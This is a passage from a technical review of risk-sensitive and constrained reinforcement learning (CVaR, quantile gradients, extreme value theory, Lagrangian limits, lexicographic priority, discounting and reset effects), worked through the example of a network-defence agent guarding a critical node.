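A quantile is the VaR at a chosen level, so CVaR at 10 per cent is the average of all the quantiles between 0 and 10 per cent. Luo and Delage use this to help the agent learn more from each episode. Unlike CVaR, a quantile can be broken down into steps, so a neural network can estimate the quantiles of the future return from each state and update those estimates after every action, as TD learning does for averages. Good episodes then affect the estimates as well as bad ones.

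At the start of an episode, the algorithm picks a random quantile below α. After each reward, it finds the quantile of the next state that would give the same total return, then evaluates the next action at that quantile. The update is a weighted mixture of the resulting quantile gradient and the standard CVaR gradient. Both are gradients of the same CVaR, so mixing them doesn't change the goal. Luo and Delage have not shown that the quantile part converges to the best policy from any starting point, but designers can reduce its weight to zero during training.

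The experiments compared the quantile method with the standard gradient method, Return Capping and other approaches on three tasks, which were crossing a maze, landing on the moon and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each method had ten training runs, with α at 10 or 20 per cent. Each batch had only 20 episodes, so the standard method learned from two or four of them. In the maze, the quantile method quickly settled on the safe route, whereas Return Capping earned high returns but did not take that route in every run. In the moon landing, only the quantile method landed on the safe side almost every time. In the balancing task, Return Capping did not consistently avoid the risky region.

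Some of the difference from the earlier tests of Return Capping may come from how the agents were trained. Mead and colleagues used larger batches and made several updates from each one, while Luo and Delage used a simpler form of training for nearly all the methods.

A rare loss could also fall below the lowest quantile that the network estimates. The quantiles are evenly spaced, so with 100 of them the lowest would be at 0.5 per cent. The lean policy loses the node in only 0.1 per cent of episodes, so all of its quantiles at the start of an episode would be 10. The network would need more than 500 evenly spaced quantiles to have one below 0.1 per cent.

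### Estimating losses beyond the sample

Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, tried to estimate the far tail from less extreme results. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that meteorologists and financial analysts use for rare events. One of its main theorems concerns how far results go past a high threshold. For many distributions, as the threshold rises, these excesses approach a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

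P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the curve is an exponential. After estimating both from moderately bad results, an analyst can use the curve to calculate probabilities for results worse than any in the sample.

Their method, EVAC, uses a neural network to estimate the distribution of future returns for each state and action. EVAC then fits a Pareto curve to the worst 4 per cent of that distribution. When it updates the network, it draws 4 per cent of its samples from the curve and the rest from the network's ordinary estimates. The agent then chooses actions with good CVaR. Somavaji NS and colleagues also show that, if the tail follows the curve, fitting it gives less noisy estimates of extreme quantiles than estimating them directly.

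The tests of EVAC used three simulated walking or running robots and a robot that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. A running robot that went too fast, for example, had a 5 per cent chance of losing 50 points on each step. This is a Bernoulli penalty, meaning that each risky step incurs either the full penalty or none. The table gives the average percentage of steps on which the robots crossed into the risky region, whether or not a penalty followed.

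| Task | EVAC | Lowest of three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Hopping robot | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Walking robot | 3.0% | 14.8% |
| One large hazard | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Several small hazards | 2.6% | 12.9% |

These are averages over five trained agents. EVAC also had the highest average CVaR in all five tasks, though for some of the robots its lead was smaller than the variation between agents. The running robot lost almost no reward by being cautious, but the walking robot earned only 173 points, against 588 for the highest-scoring competing method.

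The penalties were much more frequent than the lean policy's losses. At a rate of 5 per cent per step, a robot that spent 100 steps in the risky region would almost certainly incur at least one penalty. At 3 per cent, the lowest rate in the table, the chance would be 95 per cent. Agents therefore had plenty of penalties to learn from, so the tests provide little evidence about estimating a loss that the agent has never encountered.

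Fitting the curve also means assuming that severe results continue the pattern of milder ones. This is plausible for outages, where many short ones can help to predict an occasional long one, but it is a poor assumption for a single all-or-nothing loss. In the worst 4 per cent of the lean policy's episodes, 97.5 per cent return 10 points and 2.5 per cent return −1,990. No generalised Pareto curve has that shape. If the sample contains no losses, small variations in the agent's earnings do not indicate that a 2,000-point loss is possible. Somavaji NS and colleagues also fit the curve to the network's own estimates, so an error in those estimates carries over to the tail.

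The later methods, Return Capping and quantile gradients, learn the tail only from returns the agent has observed, so they do not extrapolate in this way.

### How much data caution requires

Deng and colleagues calculated how much data an agent needs to learn a good policy under iterated CVaR, which applies the risk measure at every step. With S states, A possible actions, a discount factor γ and an acceptable error ε in the value of the policy, the amount that guarantees success is, apart from constants and logarithms,

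S × A / ((1 − γ)⁴ × α² × ε²)

Each tenfold reduction in α, such as from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, multiplies this amount of data by 100. Deng and colleagues also proved that in some tasks every method needs an amount of data that grows at least roughly as fast as 1/α. For the hardest tasks, then, each tenfold reduction in α requires between 10 and 100 times as much data. A designer who lowers α without running more simulations may get a policy that is cautious about the wrong things.

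The result assumes a simulator in which the designers can start from any state, try any action and draw the next state as often as they like. Learning is harder for an agent that has to play whole episodes. In the earlier three-barrier example, the attacker reaches the last barrier in only 1 per cent of episodes under the lean policy, so the agent gets little practice at defending it. Yet at α = 10 per cent, the agent's score under iterated CVaR depends entirely on what happens there. For whole episodes, Deng and colleagues cite a lower bound by Du and colleagues that grows as a power of 1/α, with a higher power for longer tasks.

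Deng and colleagues separately treat the extreme case where only the worst possible total counts. The data needed then grow as 1/p, where p is the smallest non-zero probability of moving from one state to another, because the agent has to encounter each possible disaster at least once to learn that it can happen. At the lean policy's risk of about 0.00001 per step, that implies roughly 100,000 trials of every action in every state. These formulas don't apply directly to the CVaR of a whole episode, which the training methods above try to improve.

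### How rare the dangers were

The training methods all produced more cautious agents in at least some of their tests. But the dangers in those tests were far more common than the loss of a critical node:

| Test | How often the danger occurs | α |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded maze (Greenberg and colleagues; Mead and colleagues) | Guard present in 20% of episodes | 5% |
| Following a car (Greenberg and colleagues) | Hard braking in about 4% of episodes | 1% |
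| Renting servers (Greenberg and colleagues) | Surge in about 1.4% of episodes | 1% |
| Road network (Mead and colleagues) | Long delay 30% of the time on each road | 5% |
| Maze with random rewards (Luo and Delage) | Every visit to the risky square | 10% |
| Robots and hazards (Somavaji NS and colleagues) | 3–5% of steps in the risky region | 5% |
| Lean policy, for comparison | Loss in 0.1% of episodes | – |

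The server task comes closest to asset protection. The agent can't prevent or avoid a surge, so it has to pay for spare capacity in advance, much as the guarded policy gives up a point per episode. But surges are about 14 times as common as the lean policy's losses and 140 times as common as the guarded policy's. A batch of 400 one-hour episodes contains five or six surges on average, compared with 0.4 losses in 400 lean episodes and 0.04 in 400 guarded ones.

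CeSoR's sampler already had difficulty at that frequency. It could raise the overall rate of surges but could not specify exactly one per episode, so it tended to produce episodes with none or several. With one choice of settings, it failed to find the bad episodes at all. Greenberg and colleagues point out that this failure is easy to notice, because returns in the supposedly dangerous conditions are no worse than usual.

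For a loss that happens once in 1,000 episodes, the evidence therefore favours starting with the sampler and adding the other methods to it. Capping and quantile gradients make better use of the episodes an agent has, but neither can help the agent learn about a loss that never occurs in those episodes. Mead and colleagues suggest combining their method with the earlier work of Greenberg and colleagues, as do Luo and Delage, but neither group has tried it. In a network simulation, the sampler could make exploits succeed more often or choose the more dangerous attacker more often. As with any importance sampling, the designers would still have to supply the true rates.

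## Position four: limit the risk of loss instead of pricing it

Larger penalties, CVaR and more training data on losses all require designers to decide how bad losing the critical node is. Many would find it easier to say how often they could accept losing it. A factory manager may have no idea whether the operational server is worth 1,000 points or 100,000, yet be sure that losing it more than once in 2,000 episodes is unacceptable. People who hold the fourth position would make that figure a limit. The reward then covers only ordinary work, and the agent maximizes it while staying within the limit.

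In *Position* (2025), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien make the general case for limits. They argue that a penalty sets how the agent trades safety against reward, but not how safe it will be, so designers have to train the agent, check its safety, and try again. The finished agent either meets a limit or doesn't. Relaxing a limit is also a visible change, while lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They recommend limits only for non-negotiable requirements, and penalties for everything else.

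### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, which depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With one cost, the task is

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

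G is the return from ordinary work, C is the total cost of an episode and d is the limit. For the critical node, C can be set to 1 if the agent loses the node and 0 otherwise, so E[C] is the probability of loss.

Take a limit of 0.0005 losses per episode. The lean policy breaks it, with a probability of 0.001, and the guarded policy uses only a fifth of it. The agent can earn more than the guarded policy by choosing between the two at random before each episode. If it picks the lean policy with probability x, it reaches the limit when

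0.001x + 0.0001(1 − x) = 0.0005

x = 4/9

It then runs the lean policy in four episodes out of nine and earns 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 9 ≈ 9.44 points on average.

Solutions like this are normal. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), which applies the model to network defence, cites the well-known result that, in finite problems with one limit, some optimal strategy is a random mixture of two deterministic strategies.

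### How the multiplier finds a price

The most common way to train such an agent is the Lagrangian method. It charges the agent an adjustable penalty for each loss, called the multiplier and written λ, so that the agent maximises

E[G] − λ(E[C] − d)

After each round of training, the program updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ + η × (loss rate − d), or 0 if that is negative

Here η (eta) is the step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays within it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this fall lets training focus on the main reward again.

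Suppose η is 100,000 and the program uses each policy's exact loss probability. A round with the lean policy raises λ by 50, and a round with the guarded policy lowers it by 40. Starting from zero, the agent runs the lean policy for 23 rounds, until λ reaches 1,150 and the guarded policy scores higher. After that, the agent switches between the two in a repeating cycle of nine rounds, four lean and five guarded, and λ stays between 1,080 and 1,160.

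The penalty hovers around 1,111 points, the break-even value. The designers chose not to price the node, but their limit implies a price, which they can use to check the limit. At the earlier rate of $100 a point, 1,111 points is about $111,000. If losing the node would really cost $200,000, or 2,000 points, the limit is too loose, because the mixture is worth 9.44 − 0.0005 × 2,000 = 8.44 points per episode and the guarded policy is worth 8.8. An agent with a limit gives no weight to risk below it, so it will use up the whole allowance to gain less than half a point of work.

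The implied price can also jump. If the agent may switch the node off, the best solutions are:

| Limit on losses per episode | Best solution | Earnings | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Lean in every episode | 10 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | Lean in 4 of 9, guarded in the rest | 9.44 | 1,111 |
| 0.0002 | Lean in 1 of 9, guarded in the rest | 9.11 | 1,111 |
| 0.00005 | Guarded in half, switched off in half | 4.5 | 90,000 |

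Tightening the limit from 0.00011 to 0.00009 would raise the penalty for a loss from 1,111 points to 90,000, and a manager who picked a round number would have no reason to expect this. If switching off is not allowed, no policy can meet the limit in the last row and the multiplier never stops rising, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful warning.

They also tested how much trial and error the multiplier saves. A classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target, but 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. Accuracy was 84 per cent with the multiplier at the target and 74 per cent with the penalty that came closest to it. However, they could measure how far the classifier was from its target on every batch of data, and a batch of episodes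 without a loss cannot show how far an agent is from its limit on risk.

### An agent that gambles on purpose

A designer may not want a defender that picks its level of caution at random. If the factory lost the node during a lean episode, an investigator would find that a safer policy had been available and that the defender had not used it because of a random draw. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, says that in many applications it is too hard to persuade people to accept randomisation. Engineers can make the decisions reproducible by recording the random numbers, but this does not make anyone accountable for them.

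The gamble may be less stark in a real network, which usually has many policies between lean and guarded. In the intrusion model of *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, the best strategy for any multiplier has a threshold structure, so a mixture could amount to switching between two similar thresholds for taking action.

In the worked example, designers who rule out randomising have to use the guarded policy and give up 0.44 points per episode. The search for a policy also gets harder. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

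A penalty can't always produce the best non-random policy either. Suppose the best one within the limit is a third policy that earns 9.3 points and loses the node with probability 0.0005. It beats the lean policy only if L is above 1,400, and the guarded policy only if L is below 750, so no value of L makes it the best choice. The basic multiplier method also misses it and keeps alternating between lean and guarded. Ramirez and colleagues found solutions of this kind in a small mathematical test by damping changes in the multiplier.

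Finding the right multiplier once and then fixing it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. At λ = 1,111 the lean policy, the guarded policy and every mixture of them score the same, so the agent could settle on the lean policy and break the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that the robot learns to do so.

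Researchers disagree about how to make training converge. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that this cannot work when the solution is a mixture, because the policy keeps swinging between extremes. It recommends updating the multiplier faster than the policy. In its simulation, with one state and two actions, only whichever was updated more slowly, the policy or the multiplier, converged to the right value, and even the recommended version converged slowly.

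Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train an agent to learn a good policy for every value of the multiplier. The agent keeps updating the multiplier after deployment, so it continues to switch policies. They prove that its long-run average then meets the limits. With a step size of 2,000 and an update after each episode, a loss adds about 2,000 to the multiplier and an episode without a loss subtracts 1. If the multiplier started at zero, the defender would run the lean policy until it lost the node, then the guarded policy for about 890 episodes. It would respect the limit on average, but the later caution would not help a factory that cannot survive the first loss.

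### Three things to limit

The constraints so far limit the expected cost. Designers can also limit the probability that the cost exceeds some amount (a chance or VaR constraint), or the average cost over the most costly episodes (CVaR). For a single all-or-nothing loss, the choice makes little difference. If losing the node costs 2,000 points, the same policies satisfy a limit of 1 on the expected cost, a limit of 0.05 per cent on the probability of loss, and a limit of 100 on CVaR over the most costly 1 per cent of episodes.

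They differ when losses vary in size. The divided and open networks compared earlier suffer 100 points of damage in 2 per cent of episodes and 2,000 points in 0.1 per cent, respectively:

| Quantity to limit | Divided network | Open network |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of more than 50 points of damage | 2% | 0.1% |
| Probability of more than 500 points of damage | 0% | 0.1% |
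| CVaR of damage at 1% | 100 | 200 |

Any limit on expected damage treats the divided and open networks alike. A 1 per cent limit on the chance of more than 50 points of damage rules out the divided network, although its break-ins are small, and a CVaR limit of 150 rules out the open one. Like VaR, a limit on probability ignores how far the damage goes past the threshold. A CVaR limit is stricter, because if a policy's CVaR at the 1 per cent level is below some amount, its damage will also exceed that amount in at most 1 per cent of episodes.

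The last two kinds of limit require a running total of the episode's costs, much as static CVaR requires a running total of its rewards. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses a running total of costs for all three kinds and penalises the agent when the total exceeds the limit.

### Canary: estimating the tail from every episode

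A limit on probability is hard to train on for the usual reason, that few episodes break it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid counting those episodes. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often any random quantity can rise far above its average. For a cost C with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a limit ℓ above the mean,

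P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

If a robot's average cost is 40, with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is 150, the chance of reaching the limit is at most 100 / (100 + 110²), or about 0.8 per cent. This bound holds for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Canary trains the agent to keep the bound below the permitted probability ε, which keeps the true probability below ε as well. With ε at 2 per cent, the limit has to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean.

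The advantage of the mean and standard deviation is that they use every episode that had any cost, however small ε is. In a batch of 1,000 episodes with ε at 2 per cent, an estimate of CVaR depends on only the worst 20. A direct count depends on the episodes that broke the limit, which also number about 20 if the agent uses its whole allowance. At 0.1 per cent, each of these two estimates depends on a single episode.

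Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on a four-legged robot with a battery budget, a robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and a small frozen lake with icy squares. They allowed the agent to exceed the cost limit in at most 2 per cent of episodes, and trained each method 30 times. CPO (constrained policy optimisation), an established method, counted breaches directly, and CVaR-CPO limited the CVaR.

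| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Training runs that met the target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Frozen lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

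Canary had the lowest breach rate in all three tasks, though CVaR-CPO met the target just as often in the hazard task. Canary also earned the least of the three methods in every task, largely because it uses a bound that has to hold for every possible distribution. Assuming a particular distribution would be riskier. In the battery task, the limit typically ended up 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the actual breach rate was about two million times higher than the one in a billion episodes expected under a normal distribution.

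Canary helps only when costs are common. Each movement of the battery robot used some energy, so every episode showed how close the robot was to its limit. If the only cost is the loss of the critical node, 999 out of 1,000 lean episodes have a cost of zero, and the mean and standard deviation depend on the same single episode as a direct count. Tangri and Calliess state that the advantage disappears once episodes with any cost are rarer than ε.

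### Safety first, then everything else

Some designers would rather not choose a limit. Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, the agent first minimises the risk of loss, then picks the policy that earns most among those that are equally safe. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed a family of algorithms for this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and they point out that designers don't need to know in advance how safe an agent can be. If the guarded policy is the safest available, no policy can meet a limit of 0.00005, but strict priority still selects the guarded policy. Strict priority also matches how people talk about safety, as something that comes before profit.

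Under strict priority, a tiny gain in safety overrides everything else. Suppose another policy loses the node with probability 0.000099 instead of 0.0001, but interrupts users so often that it earns 0.01 points instead of 9. Strict priority selects this policy, even though it prevents only one loss in a million episodes and gives up nearly all the useful work. For the same reason, an agent that can switch the node off will do so. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which develops the theory with AI safety in mind, accepts this as part of the definition: an infinitesimal gain in the first objective outweighs a large gain in the second.

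Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raised the same difficulty for moral theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others. He argued that when outcomes are uncertain, such theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. For a network defender, such a priority would probably be absurdly demanding, because almost any action slightly changes the attacker's chances, so the value of ordinary work would never affect a decision. Ignoring risks below some minimum would help, but a thousand actions that each fall below it can add up to a serious risk.

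Having to estimate the risks makes this worse, because a tiny error can lead the agent to sacrifice useful work for a safety gain that does not exist. Skalse and colleagues therefore have the agent treat options as equal if their values are within a set tolerance of each other. Their proof that the agent reaches the ideal policy requires a tolerance smaller than any real difference between two actions' values, which designers generally cannot work out beforehand. A larger tolerance brings back a limit on risk. If the safest policy has a risk of 0.0001 and the tolerance is 0.0004, the agent may accept any risk up to 0.0005.

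Practical experience is also limited. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the few existing methods as heuristics, some of which fail to reach the goal. They also propose fixes.

### Blocking dangerous actions

The strictest limit is a rule that forbids the agent from taking certain actions. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a requirement directly where the structure of the problem allows it, because the requirement then holds throughout training as well as afterwards. For example, an engineer could forbid a defender from isolating the operational server during production, and would then need no penalty or sample of losses.

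But the engineer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous in which situations. In CAGE 2 the danger comes from the attacker, and the defender's worst action may be to monitor the network while an intruder advances. A rule against monitoring at such times would depend on where the intruder is, which the defender cannot always see. Tangri and Calliess note that planning methods that bound the probability of a breach also need a known model of the environment.

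An infinite penalty does not solve this problem. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that gives the agent a reward of minus infinity once it has used up its cost allowance, to make a breach almost impossible. If the allowance is zero losses, the lean and guarded policies both have an expected return of minus infinity, because each has some chance of losing the node. Only switching the node off has a finite expected return.

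### Can anyone tell whether the agent meets the limit?

The obvious objection is that a limit on a rare event is as hard to check as a penalty is to learn from. With a limit of 0.0005 and 100 episodes to a batch, a batch without a loss looks safe and a batch with one loss looks 20 times over the limit. The multiplier therefore rises sharply after each loss and falls slowly between losses, whatever the agent's policy. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that noisy estimates keep multipliers from settling, and that an agent which meets a limit in training may break it in use. They reply that penalties suffer from the same noise and generalise no better. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers penalties, but the loss is still just as hard to observe.

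A limit on the risk of loss is easier to audit than a price on it. An inspector who has never seen the reward function can still test the claim that the agent loses the node less than once in 2,000 episodes. About 6,000 episodes without a loss would establish this with 95 per cent confidence. The lean policy would pass that test about once in 400 attempts, and the guarded policy would pass a little more than half the time. The optimal mixture would pass only 5 per cent of the time, because its loss rate is exactly at the limit. Designers who expect an audit should therefore train the agent to a stricter limit than they announce.

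They can also limit warning signs, which are more frequent. In the earlier example with three barriers, the attacker reaches the last one in 1 per cent of lean episodes, ten times as often as it takes the node. A limit of 0.5 per cent on reaching that barrier would provide far more events from which to adjust the multiplier. In CAGE 2, they could limit the time an attacker spends on the enterprise servers, which also suits Canary because it builds up step by step.

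The agent can meet the limit while leaving the node poorly protected. Suppose it strengthens the first two barriers until each fails 7 per cent of the time, and leaves the last one undefended to save effort. The attacker reaches the last barrier in 0.49 per cent of episodes, just within the limit, and takes the node in all of them. This rate of loss is nearly five times the lean policy's. A limit on warning signs is safe only if the loss itself is also limited or penalised.

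## Is expected reward the wrong goal, or is it wrongly set up?

An agent may neglect the critical node because it was given the wrong goal. Perhaps nobody who owns one irreplaceable machine should judge a policy by its average return. Alternatively, average return may be the right goal, but the task is set up so that the loss counts for less than it should. Designers who mistake this setup error for a wrong goal will switch to CVaR or a limit on risk without fixing the task.

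The obvious fault is a penalty that is too small. Sampling error and reward clipping can also make a correct penalty ineffective. Problems caused by discounting, resets, episodes that end early and unrealistic attacks are harder to spot because the penalty still looks right.

### Losses that arrive late

*ACDZero* (2026) describes a defender for the fourth CAGE challenge that trains with a discount factor of 0.99 on episodes of 500 steps. With that discount, a penalty 500 steps away keeps 0.7 per cent of its weight, so a penalty L of 2,000 counts as about 13 points. If the earnings in the worked example arrive evenly over 500 steps and any loss comes on the last step, the break-even penalty rises from 1,111 to about 33,000.

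Discounting shrinks the penalty less as the loss gets closer. Ten steps before the attacker reaches the node, the penalty counts at 90 per cent, so the agent still has a reason to act at the last moment. Discounting most weakens the incentive to take early precautions. Suppose that setting up a decoy on the first step deducts 1 point from the reward and lowers the chance of a loss 500 steps later by one percentage point. Without discounting, the decoy is worth 20 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 0.13, so the agent does not set it up. This is probably less of a problem in the fourth CAGE challenge than in a task with one late loss, because the challenge's penalties for interrupted users can arise throughout an episode.

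Designers can test whether discounting is the cause by recording episodes of both policies and scoring them with and without the discount. If the guarded policy ranks higher without the discount and lower with it, discounting is the cause. A discount factor of 0.9986 would give a loss 500 steps away half the weight of an immediate one, though predicting returns that far ahead usually slows training. The discount belongs in the goal only if the owner cares less about later losses. At 0.99, the owner would have to consider a loss at the end of a 500-step episode about 1/150 as important as one at the start.

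### A network that always comes back

Training usually restores the network at the start of each episode. An agent that loses a node receives a penalty and starts the next episode with the node working again. If a real factory could never replace the node, it would also lose all the value the node would have provided later.

Suppose a lost node stays lost in later episodes and the reward includes no penalty for losing it. The lean policy keeps the node for 1,000 episodes on average, so it earns an expected 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 points. The guarded policy earns 9 / 0.0001 = 90,000, nine times as much. Training that restores the network after each episode hides this advantage, because without a penalty the lean policy earns 10 points per episode and the guarded policy earns 9.

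Discounting can hide it as well. If g is the discount from one episode to the next and p is the probability of loss, the expected lifetime value is

earnings / (1 − g(1 − p))

| Discount per episode | Lean policy | Guarded policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 910 | 891 |
| 0.999 | 5,003 | 8,183 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

The guarded policy scores higher only when g is above about 0.992. At that value, a loss destroys about 1,111 points of discounted future earnings, the same as the break-even penalty. For 100-step episodes, a discount factor of 0.992 per episode is about 0.99992 per step. The more usual 0.99 per step is about 0.37 per episode, so removing the resets would not be enough by itself to make the guarded policy score higher.

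Most nodes can be replaced at some price. If the factory stands idle after each loss until a replacement arrives, the guarded policy has the higher long-run average reward once the stoppage lasts more than 125 episodes. Lost earnings over 125 episodes again come to about 1,111 points. Designers can therefore keep the resets and include the lost production in L, or simulate the stoppage and leave it out of L, but doing both would count the lost production twice.

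*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot with the same problem. The robot gains 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

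Expected return gives the sensible answer for the robot as long as the calculation covers its whole life. Baumann and colleagues use the robot to argue against optimising the expected value, but the misleading figure is the average for one trip. The expected total over the robot's life is about 8,900 points on the direct route and grows without limit on the safe one. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards if the routes are compared trip for trip. Comparing them by time is fairer because the direct route takes half as long, and the safe route then moves ahead after about 1,900 steps.

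Designers can test for this fault by joining recorded episodes into one long run in which a lost node stays lost. If the guarded policy then overtakes the unguarded one in total reward, the resets between episodes were hiding the value of survival.

### When losing the node ends the episode

Some simulators end the episode when the agent loses the critical node. If every remaining step would bring a penalty, the agent can score higher by losing the node early. Suppose a defender has 80 steps left and cannot recover a server held by the attacker, which deducts 1 point per step. Losing the critical node now would deduct 50 points and end the episode. Keeping it until the last step would deduct 80, so the defender scores 30 points more by giving the node up.

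*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) explains that temporal-difference learning usually assigns a value of zero to the state in which an episode ends. If all rewards are negative, zero is better than anything the agent can get by continuing, so training pushes it back towards endings it has already found, including failures. If all rewards are positive, training pushes it away from endings, including successes.

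Experiments on imitation learning, in which an agent gets its reward from examples of good behaviour, have measured both effects. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with only positive rewards always kept going until the time limit without learning the task. In a task with several possible endings, agents with only negative rewards finished sooner than agents with mixed rewards but succeeded less often.

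A bias towards long episodes can be mistaken for competence in an asset-protection agent, because the agent's task is to last longer. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that can expose this kind of bias. In both tasks, the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes does well in one and badly in the other.

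Designers can test whether episode length affects how a defender's policies rank by adding the same number to every step's reward in the recorded scores. This cannot change the ranking when all episodes have the same length, so if the ranking changes, episode length is influencing the result. Designers can remove that influence by running every episode to the same length, as *Less is more?* (2025) did in a network-defence study with 100 steps per episode. They then have to decide how much reward the agent should lose on each step after the node is lost.

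### Attacks that are too rare or too simple

Expected return weights each loss by its probability in the simulator. With L = 2,000, the guarded policy has the higher expected return only if the simulated loss rates are at least 56 per cent of the true ones. Below that, the agent chooses the lean policy, even though the penalty and the objective are both right.

Someone has to choose these rates. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes how the fourth CAGE challenge programs in a small probability that a simulated user falls for a phishing message and lets the attacker onto a random machine. The attackers in CAGE 2 are fixed scripts, so a defender could learn to stop the two active ones and still be vulnerable to an attacker who waits, changes route or ignores decoys.

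Training can also overstate how often attacks happen. Every CAGE 2 episode starts with an intruder already on a user machine. If a real factory has an intruder in only one episode out of 100, an agent trained on CAGE 2 would act as if attacks were 100 times more common than they are, and would interrupt users too often.

Scoring both policies over a range of attack rates, and against an attacker that neither faced in training, shows whether the choice between them depends on the estimate of the threat. It does if the ranking changes within the range that security experts consider plausible. Replacing expected reward with a limit on the loss rate would not remove that dependence. A policy with a simulated loss rate of 0.0005 would meet a limit of 0.0005, but if the simulator understates the danger by half, the policy would lose the node once in 1,000 episodes.

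### One owner and many imagined copies

Some critics think expected return would be the wrong goal even in a perfect simulator. It averages over every way an episode could go, as if the owner had thousands of identical factories and could offset the losses of a few with the profits of most, but the owner has only one. Over 1,000 episodes, the node has a 37 per cent chance of surviving under the lean policy and a 90 per cent chance under the guarded policy.

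| Over 1,000 episodes, with no replacement and no penalty | Lean policy | Guarded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the node survives | 37% | 90% |
| Average earnings | 6,323 | 8,565 |
| Median earnings | 6,930 | 9,000 |

These figures support the guarded policy, but they do not show that averaging is the mistake. The guarded policy ranks first by both the average over imagined copies and the median, which describes a typical copy. An average over separate episodes would favour the lean policy if each episode began with a restored node and carried no penalty.

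Baumann and colleagues give a better example, a betting game. Players start with 100 points and can stake their whole total on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent and tails removes 40 per cent, so the expected total grows by 5 per cent per round if they stake everything. But one head and one tail multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the expected total is about 13,150 points, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about half a point left. A few players with enormous totals produce the high average. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with a standard algorithm also ended up with less than they started with.

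Such a process is non-ergodic, which means that the average over many runs differs from the average over time in a single long run. *Beyond expected value* (2025) describes an extreme case in which expected reward grows exponentially while the time average of almost every run falls to zero. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises reward per step over an endless run, does not help in the betting game because it still takes an expectation over runs.

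Rare losses at the critical node pull the average below the typical result, whereas rare wins in the betting game raise it above. With L = 2,000, the lean policy averages 8 points per restored episode, but its typical episode earns 10. An owner who ignored the imagined copies and looked only at the typical episode would choose the lean policy.

The average over time in one endless run has a different weakness. If nobody can replace the node, both policies eventually lose it and earn nothing from then on. The time average is therefore zero for both, even though one keeps the node ten times as long. This average works for the delivery robot because the safe route has no risk.

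An owner who cares only about their own node can still use expected reward. If they want only the best chance of survival, they can give the agent 1 point if the node still works after 1,000 episodes and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected return equal to the probability of survival. The case for averaging rests on the expected-utility axioms, which apply even to a single choice by a single owner.

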